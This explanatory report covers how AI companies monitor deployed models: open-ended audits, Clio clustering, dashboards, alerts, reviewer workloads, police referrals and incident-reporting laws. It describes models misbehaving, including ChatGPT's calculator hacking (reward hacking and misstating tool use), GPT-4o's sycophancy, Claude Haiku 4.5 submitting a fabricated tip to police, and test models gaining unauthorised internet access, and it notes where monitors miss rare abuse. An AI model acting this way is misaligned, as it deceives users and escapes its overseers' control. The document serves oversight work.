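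*Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) used a similar procedure on search-engine and Twitter advertisements for illegal goods and services. A language model labelled the advertisements in its own words, producing more than 2,900 different labels, and then merged these into groups. Eight of the groups, including usury, illegal immigration and software piracy, were missing from earlier studies, although the crimes themselves are not new. The researchers' own list of 12 categories ended with "others", where an advertisement for an illegal loan would presumably have gone. A company with a category like this should probably read what is in it from time to time.

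*AuditBench* (2026) shows how to turn a description of a new problem into a count of how often it occurs. The researchers trained models to have hidden quirks and sent AI agents to investigate them. Later, a language model scanned 11,060 transcripts of these investigations for problems that nobody had planted. It found one that the researchers could reproduce, in which a model failed to stop at the end of its reply and wrote the user's next message as well. A classifier built for this behaviour flagged 20.3% of the transcripts. All but 5 of the 2,240 flagged transcripts came from models trained with one particular method, KTO, so the researchers knew where to look for the cause. But a behaviour this common is easy to find, and calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was almost 600 times rarer.

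#### Calculator hacking

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for 17.5% of 2,346. The model opens its web browser tool, uses it to do the calculation and then behaves as though it had searched for information. The answer is correct, so the user has no reason to complain. A grader that checks for lies about tools might not flag the reply either, because OpenAI's definition covers misstated or invented results, and the tool did return this number.

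Williams and colleagues classify calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking is the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series. They report that their automated audit, run on simulated replies, would have found it before OpenAI released GPT-5.1.

However, they showed this only in retrospect, when they already knew about the behaviour. People who know what an audit should find may choose instructions or groupings that help it succeed, even without meaning to. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. A stronger test would be to plant several invented misbehaviours in a sample, at different rates, and have a team unaware of them run the audit.

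After the release of GPT-5.4, the team audited real conversations with the model and found no new kind of misalignment. This result is more reassuring if the audit could have detected even rare behaviours.

#### How rare is too rare?

The team preregistered its calculation of this limit. The sample contained about 700,000 conversations, with one reply graded in each. The team assumed that there were at most ten new kinds of behaviour to find, and that the audit would find any that occurred at least ten times in the sample. It accepted a 5% chance of missing any kind whose true rate was at or above the limit.

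Dividing the 5% among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each, the same reasoning as in the Bonferroni correction. The limit is therefore the rate at which only 0.5% of samples would contain nine or fewer occurrences. If λ is the expected number of occurrences, the chance of nine or fewer is very nearly

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

This equals 0.5% when λ is 20. Twenty occurrences in 700,000 replies is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, or about one in 35,000.

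The expected number has to be 20 instead of 10 because counts vary from sample to sample:

| True rate per 100,000 | Expected occurrences in 700,000 replies | Chance of fewer than ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5.6 | 94% |
| 1.43 | 10 | 46% |
| 2.00 | 14 | 11% |
| 2.86 | 20 | 0.5% |

The first row uses GPT-5.2's rate for extremism. If extremism occurred at that rate but nobody had thought of it as a category, a sample of this size would usually contain too few cases for the audit to be sure of finding it. A service that gives 100 million replies a day could produce up to 2,860 violations of an unknown kind daily and still be within the limit.

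The limit depends little on the assumed number of new kinds. It would be 2.2 per 100,000 with one kind and 3.4 with a hundred.

The assumption that the audit misses nothing that occurs ten times matters much more. It is plausible if the model reading the conversations has an independent chance of detecting each occurrence. Even if that chance is only 30%, the model would detect at least one of ten occurrences 97% of the time. But a single odd description among thousands may be dropped during grouping and adjudication. If adjudicators approve only behaviours with ten descriptions, and the model describes one occurrence in five, the expected number of occurrences has to be 100 instead of 20, which raises the limit to about 14 per 100,000.

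An audit that finds nothing is even less informative if the model reading the replies doesn't recognise the behaviour as wrong. A model that tends to flatter users, for example, may read thousands of flattering replies and report nothing. The audit then puts no upper limit on how common the behaviour is, because it could be in half of the replies and the audit would still miss it.

### Clio: grouping similar conversations

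Reading replies one at a time will also miss abuse in which every conversation looks innocent. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic looks for such patterns by grouping similar conversations, so that staff can see what people use Claude for without reading the conversations themselves. Suppose someone asks Claude for search keywords for a web page about garden sheds. Clio processes the conversation in five steps:

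1. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, summarises the request in at most two sentences and leaves out names and other private details. Clio can also record other features, such as the language, the number of turns or a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is.
2. An embedding model turns the summary into a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, so a request for "SEO terms for outdoor storage" ends up close to this one.
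3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into k clusters. It assigns each summary to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its summaries and repeats.
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, then writes a name and a short description. Seeing the neighbours helps it choose a name that fits only this cluster.
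5. Claude arranges the clusters under broader headings. Staff explore them on a map, which they can colour by language, growth or the share of conversations that a safety classifier flagged.

Anthropic estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations, so a company could afford to do this often.

When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model also removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained details that could identify a person or a small group, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

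#### How accurate it is

Anthropic's staff compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The summaries' main fault was that they left out some requests from long conversations on several topics, although they usually included the most harmful ones. Staff also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

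To test the whole process, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did about equally well in all 15 languages. It was right 84% of the time on a second set about subjects such as drug manufacturing and dangerous home surgery. Tamkin and colleagues think the drop is partly because Claude was evasive about such subjects, both when it wrote the test conversations and when it sorted them.

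The 84% figure is more relevant to safety monitoring, but neither test shows how well Clio finds something unexpected. In both tests, the team gave Clio the correct list of topics and measured whether conversations were placed under the right one. The team also ran Clio without the list and judged the resulting groups sensible, which is closer to the real task but harder to score.

#### What it found

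Clio revealed a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a grader reading them one by one should have passed them all. Anthropic removed the accounts because the requests together were coordinated abuse. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. A third investigation found people reselling access to Claude.

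Staff also used Clio when they expected new kinds of misuse. After the launch of computer use, they clustered conversations in which Claude had operated a computer. Before the 2024 US elections, a model selected conversations related to US politics or voting, and Clio clustered them. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already banned.

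Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's existing classifiers. For a random sample of 500,000 conversations, the team compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed were the interesting ones:

| Cluster or type of conversation | What the classifiers did |
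|---|---|
| Advice on CVs and job applications | Often flagged harmless conversations |
| Programming questions close to security or networking | Often flagged harmless conversations |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters | Often flagged harmless conversations |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often failed to flag violations |
| Uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence | Flagged 60% |
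| Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes | Flagged 31% |

This comparison takes little effort and can find errors that affect a whole type of conversation. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the personal details in CVs made them look like attempts to track someone. However, the comparison treated concern scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as correct. In a check on 200 conversations, those scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores, so some of the apparent classifier errors may be errors in the scores.

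#### What small clusters hide

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies Clio's privacy, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. This minimum would hide any pattern that occurs in fewer than 5 of every 100,000 conversations in a sample of a million, or fewer than 50 of every 100,000 in a sample of 100,000. A minimum number of accounts per cluster would hide violations that all come from one account, so the API customer with the many child-abuse violations could have disappeared from the results.

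For this reason, Anthropic drops both minimums when it uses Clio for safety work, and a few authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. But rare abuse can still go unnoticed. Suppose 4 of the 100 conversations in a cluster about chemistry homework concern nerve agents. Claude reads 50 summaries to name the cluster, and on average two of them will be about nerve agents. It is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two, so it will call the cluster something like "Assist with chemistry homework". The cluster's average concern score will barely rise either. If the harmless conversations score 1 and the other four score 5, the average is 1.16. Sorting clusters by their highest score would reveal the problem but produce more false alarms.

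Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They also keep the number of clusters secret, because knowing it would help abusers work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own cluster.

Clustering requests is also a poor way to find new model behaviour. Calculator hacking would be scattered among clusters about arithmetic, since the users asked for nothing unusual. Clio could cluster conversations by their answers to another question, such as "What did the assistant do wrong?", but that would essentially make it an open-ended audit.

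#### Stronger privacy and weaker detection

Clio's privacy protections rely largely on language models following instructions. *CLIOPATRA* shows that an attacker can defeat these protections by adding specially written conversations to the data, which cause details from another user's conversation to leak into the published summaries.

*Urania* (2025) had already proposed a similar system with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The system adds random noise to make its output almost equally likely with or without any one record. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) uses the same kind of guarantee. Its software first produces a protected statistical description of the data, and the language model only puts this description into words, so the model has no private text to leak.

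These designs are better suited to publishing research on how people use AI than to monitoring safety. They keep any one person's conversations from having much effect on the output, and this unavoidably includes conversations in which that person misuses the system.

### Reports from users and outsiders

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April 2025. Over the weekend it became clear that the model was sycophantic, meaning overly flattering or agreeable. Besides praising users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it also supported delusions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

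The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Its scores on standard tests looked good, and the safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old version, and people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But no launch test measured sycophancy, and research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI trusted the users' positive reactions over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

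User ratings may have contributed to the sycophancy. The update was trained partly with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI says such feedback can favour agreeable replies. A company that counted thumbs-down ratings to monitor sycophancy might therefore have concluded that the model was improving. Public complaints were more informative, perhaps because people could judge flattering replies that someone else had received.

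OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. The 20 categories in its 2026 production study still don't include general sycophancy. The study has categories for replies that reinforce delusions or encourage dependence, but a reply that enthusiastically praises a terrible business plan could pass every grader.

In a less serious case, a vague complaint led staff to a specific verbal habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users said that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal habits. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 used the words even more often.

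Staff then split the count by the personality that users had selected for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies. The team then traced the habit to a training reward that favoured metaphors with creatures in them. The habit had also spread to replies without the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. A single mention of a goblin is harmless, but the same steps would work for a dangerous habit, and counting words doesn't require a grader.

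Outsiders can also report harms that wouldn't appear in conversation logs. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a list of AI harms from social media posts rather than from an existing list, and compares it with an expert list from MIT. The posts described several harms missing from the MIT list, including algorithms treating gig workers unequally, extra work caused by adopting AI too early, and grief when a company shuts down an AI companion. That grief may begin only after the conversations stop, so even a perfect grader of conversations could miss it.

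Tips can also reveal failures in a company's own operations. The Next Web reports that a tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover a second problem on the contractor platforms where its bioweapon classifiers had not been running.

### From a finding to a category

Once staff have found a new behaviour, they need a definition that a grader can apply. Under OpenAI's definition of calculator hacking, for example, a model that openly says it is using the browser to do a sum is not committing a violation. The definition should also include a rule for classifying replies that fit an existing category too, such as lying about tools. Otherwise graders may put cases in the new category that they would once have counted under the old one, making the old rate appear to fall.

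The grader must receive the evidence that the definition requires. For calculator hacking, that evidence is the model's tool calls, because the final answer alone does not show how the model did the sum.

People then need to label some conversations to check the grader. When OpenAI looked for other creatures that its models overused, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A grader that flagged every animal would have counted those legitimate mentions too. The test conversations should also differ from those that inspired the definition, since a grader written around ten examples will probably recognise those ten.

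Next, staff run the grader on old samples. Otherwise, the chart would begin on the day someone wrote the definition, and a behaviour that had been common for a year would look new. Old samples can also help to check the grader. If calculator hacking began with GPT-5.1 and the grader flags 8 in 100,000 replies from GPT-5, those flags are probably mistakes, so 8 in 100,000 is a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. The rate could be higher for GPT-5.1, which may produce more harmless replies that resemble the violation.

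Searching old records can take a lot of computing and may still find a problem late. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic looked for models that had gained unauthorised access to the internet during cybersecurity tests. One case from January was not discovered until August. Anthropic had kept these test records, but it deletes some customers' data after 30 days, so a search of that data in August could not have found a case from January.

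The sample in which staff discovered a behaviour is a poor first point for a trend chart, because staff are more likely to notice a behaviour when it happens to be unusually common. Suppose the true rate is 1 per 100,000, so that a sample of 700,000 replies contains seven cases on average, and staff notice the behaviour only if there are at least ten. About 17% of samples contain that many, and those samples average 11.2 cases. The first published rate would then be about 1.6 per 100,000, and the next sample would probably show a fall of nearly 40% even though the true rate had not changed. Williams and colleagues registered a plan to run a new grader on the same sample as the audit. That is enough to check whether a behaviour occurred ten times, but a trend should start from a fresh sample.

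Staff should also measure the rate before anyone fixes the problem. Anthropic says it may respond to a flagged issue by changing a model's training rewards or system prompt, and either can change the rate. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt within days to reduce the model's sycophancy, but its account gives no rate from before or after, so readers cannot tell how much the change helped.

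## Dashboards, alerts and who has to act

Staff usually follow violation rates on a dashboard, a page of charts and tables that software updates as graders work through new samples. *Monitor*, part of an Australian government standard, treats intervention and incident response as parts of monitoring, along with performance evaluation and anomaly detection. A dashboard should therefore make clear who has to respond when a rate moves. For each category, it should show:

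- the rate with its 95% interval, and the number of turns graded;
- the baseline;
- the same rate split by model, product, language and severity;
- the dates of new models, new system prompts and new graders;
- the name of the person who has to respond.

### A total that hides the worst news

Suppose a company grades 400,000 assistant turns a week and tracks four categories of violating reply. The rates are flags per 100,000 turns:

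| Category | Usual rate | This week | 95% interval | Flags this week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 300 | 270 | 254–286 | 1,080 |
| Sexual content | 100 | 95 | 85–105 | 380 |
| Harassment | 60 | 58 | 51–65 | 232 |
| Help with planning violence | 2 | 8 | 5–11 | 32 |
| Total | 462 | 431 | | 1,724 |

Flags for help with planning violence have quadrupled, but the total has fallen by 7%, so a manager who saw only the bottom row would think the week had gone well. Violence-planning flags make up less than 2% of all flags, and the fall in flags for fabricated facts alone is five times as large as their rise. Giving serious flags more weight would make the total go up, but the size of the increase would depend on the weight chosen. It is simpler to give each serious category its own row.

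The breakdown by product shows that the rise came from a voice mode the company launched at the start of the week. It produced 26 of the 32 flags from only 20,000 of the turns, a rate of 130 per 100,000, compared with 1.6 everywhere else. If the company had introduced a new grader on the same day, staff would have to rule that out before blaming the voice mode, so the chart needs to show the dates of both product launches and grader changes.

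A zero in a small slice of the data can be misleading. If 4,000 of the graded turns are in Hindi and none is flagged for planning violence, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 75 per 100,000, almost forty times the usual rate. "Too few to tell" would be better in that cell than a green zero. A zero can also mean that a grader has stopped running, as the classifiers had on Anthropic's contractor platforms, so the dashboard should show when each grader last ran and on how many turns.

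### Two kinds of alert

Alerts for common harms should depend on the rate. A single fabricated fact doesn't need an urgent response, but the training team should get an alert if the rate stays 20% above its baseline for two weeks. CUSUM or a control chart can set the exact limit.

For the gravest harms, a single case should trigger an alert. If someone asks for help attacking a named school, a person should read the conversation that day, whether or not the model refused and whatever the weekly rate is. This alert has to run on all traffic. A service that handles 100 million turns a day and grades 400,000 a week examines one turn in 1,750, so its weekly sample would almost certainly miss the request.

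Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard in the company's own testing that a single case can trigger. A classifier looks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Stopping the task first makes sense because an agent can do a lot of damage before a reviewer opens the alert. But when a user makes a threat, ending the conversation does not remove the danger, and someone still has to decide what to do about the person.

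### How many reviewers an alert needs

Every alert that goes to a human takes up working time:

reviewers needed = flags per day × minutes per case / minutes each reviewer can spend reading per day

Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 contain a serious threat of violence. A classifier scores each conversation, and reviewers read those that score above a cutoff the company chooses. Each case takes ten minutes, so a reviewer, who can read for six hours a day, can get through 36 cases a day.

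| Cutoff | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags per day | Precision | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.001% | 600 | 83% | 17 |
| Medium | 80% | 0.01% | 1,800 | 44% | 50 |
| Low | 95% | 0.1% | 10,950 | 9% | 304 |

Moving from the medium to the low cutoff finds another 150 threats a day but adds 9,150 flags. Only 1.6% of the extra flags are real threats, so reviewers spend about ten hours reading for each additional threat they find. Moving from the high to the medium cutoff requires only 40 minutes of reading for each additional threat.

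Whether ten hours is too much depends on the harm. A flag is worth reading if the chance that it is real is at least

minutes per case / minutes the company is willing to spend to find one real case

A company willing to spend 20 hours to find one death threat should read any flag with at least a 0.8% chance of being real (10 minutes out of 1,200). On average, the extra flags at the low cutoff meet this minimum. If the company would spend only half an hour to find a crude insult, the minimum would be 33%. Even the medium cutoff would then be too low if the classifier performed equally well on insults, because only a quarter of the flags it adds would be real. For insults, the company could use the high cutoff, or let software send a warning and have people read only a small sample to check the rate.

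The number of flags also varies from day to day. If the company hires 50 reviewers for the medium cutoff and a shooting in the news pushes flags up to 2,400 a day, the backlog grows by 600 a day. After a week it reaches 4,200 cases, more than two days' work. If reviewers read cases in order of arrival, a new threat would go unread for those two days. A priority score like the one in Claude's self-assessment lets them read the worst cases first.

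Some searches are too large for people to review at any cutoff. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for break-ins by Claude. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts. At ten minutes each, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to review them, so Anthropic had Claude do it. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding the known incidents is reassuring, but it was an easy test because people had designed the search after seeing them.

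### Sending a finding to the right team

An alert says that something has happened, but the remedy depends on what a reviewer finds. Suppose reviewers read the 26 flags from the voice mode and sort them like this:

| What the reviewers find | Flags | Owner | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes for audio dramas that the rule neither clearly allows nor forbids | 9 | Policy staff | Clarify the rule and regrade old samples |
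| Advice that the model refuses to give in writing | 13 | Model training | Change the system prompt now and retrain later |
| Questions from one account about a real school | 3 | Enforcement | Ban the user and consider calling the police |
| A request from someone using a customer's stolen login | 1 | Security | Lock the account and warn the customer |

If the whole batch went to the training team, they might train the model to refuse drama writers, and nobody would look into the person asking about the school. The category's owner should keep the case open until all four teams have finished. The dashboard can then show whether the fix for the model's replies worked. At the old rate of about 2 flags per 100,000 voice turns, another 20,000 turns would usually produce none, so seven or eight would show that the problem was still there.

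Outside specialists can help with unclear rules. Anthropic asks experts in subjects such as terrorism and child safety to test its policies against the model's replies to difficult prompts, and uses the results to change its policies, training and detection. It can also respond to misuse without closing an account. Before releasing computer use, Anthropic judged that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, and made it possible to switch off the tool for suspicious accounts.

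Enforcement staff often need to review a whole account, because each conversation may look innocent by itself. For computer use and possible cyberattacks, Anthropic summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together. Staff also compare an account's activity with typical use and look for unusual spikes. Depending on what they find, they may warn the user or close the account.

OpenAI says it tries to ban a user as soon as it confirms a bannable offence. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. When a business customer's conversations stay with the customer, the customer's own security team receives Anthropic's Safety Cases and may be the first to investigate.

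### When the company calls the police

OpenAI sends a small number of cases to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk using structured criteria. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. A case can meet this standard even if the user has not named a target, a weapon and a time, because someone planning an attack may not tell a chatbot all three. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

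Decisions about how to act on an alert can matter more than detection. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* describes a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which the suspect had used ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff had flagged the suspect's conversations for possible links to violence, and the company banned the account but did not alert the police. Months later, the suspect allegedly killed eight people and injured at least 25. A better classifier would not have changed the outcome, because the company had already found the account.

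OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no baseline for this figure (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026) and no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). The number could have doubled since the spring because threats became more common or because OpenAI lowered its threshold after Tumbler Ridge. It would be more informative to know how many cases reviewers investigated, how long each decision took and how often the police found a real danger. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be a good place for those figures.

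Anthropic has also reported users. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a critical article on a consultancy's website, describes two cases:

- On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user in San Francisco claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as the target. Anthropic banned the account and notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September.
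- Six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, reviewers read them and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her on a felony charge. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

Brinsa criticizes Anthropic's policies for covering what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, against what threshold, or what happens to conversations below that threshold. In San Francisco, for example, nearly four days passed between the threat and the call, and outsiders cannot tell whether detection or review caused the delay. Brinsa does not argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent.

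Chatbots are also unreliable sources on who decides to involve the police. Brinsa describes a study by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, that put this question to chatbots from three companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not state Anthropic's thresholds for review. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 said that human moderators would review threats in real time, but the service's English terms allow the company to read conversations without requiring it to.

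ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 US prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies in December 2026, seeking a firmer commitment. They complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when users indicate a plan to harm others. They asked companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams.

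A mandatory rule would still need a threshold. NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes that companies refer a case to the authorities, after human review, when the threat is credible, specific and imminent. Companies would use discretion with material that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and might direct the user to 988, the US crisis line. OpenAI's criteria differ mainly in allowing for threats that lack details. Requiring specifics would spare more people a police visit over a joke or a diary entry, but it could also exclude an attacker who never mentions the target.

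A company has a reasonable argument for keeping the exact threshold secret, since people could word their messages to stay below it. But it could publish the rest of Brinsa's list, including who makes the decision, the typical delay and the number of cases at each stage, without helping anyone avoid detection.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during Anthropic's own testing, not a customer's conversation. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, including the police department's site for unsolved murders.

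Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description," although the site contained no description of a perpetrator.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
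| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* gives the date of the notification. Almost nine-tenths of the delay before the police heard about the tip was detection delay, the time between an event and its discovery. Calling the police on 28 September would have saved only nine days.

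The police called the delay "unacceptable". The site happened to mark the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective wasted time on it. The evidence was in Anthropic's logs from the start. A single-case trigger for any form that a model submits to a government website could have found the tip the same day, and few tests should need to submit such a form. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably detect such behaviour.

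Anthropic took even longer to find the January 2026 break-in, which it discovered only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, did not include the ones from the break-in, and staff found them while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. Both delays involved systems that Anthropic runs itself, with full access to the logs. They do not show how quickly it notices problems in customers' traffic, where it has other detection systems but sometimes less data.

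### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union each have a law that sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents:

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
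| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Generally 15 days after becoming aware of one, 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

These laws cover far less than a violation dashboard does. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four things: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or, outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Neither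 the false tip in Philadelphia nor a doubling in the rate of harassing replies meets this definition of an incident.

The deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident. If the laws had covered the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic's nine days would have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's 72-hour limit. The 72 days before anyone noticed would not have counted under either law. A company that monitors poorly can therefore report an incident months after it happened and still comply.

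Article 72 of the EU's AI Act partly closes this gap by requiring providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how each system performs throughout its life. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants, but usually not general-purpose chatbots. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

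None of these provisions requires a company to publish violation rates. Two other laws come closer. The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. It was written for services that carry other people's content, and the indicators measure the moderation software's mistakes, not how often users encounter violations. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The state will publish the data, but operators will not have to report the number of users or conversations, so readers will not be able to calculate a rate.
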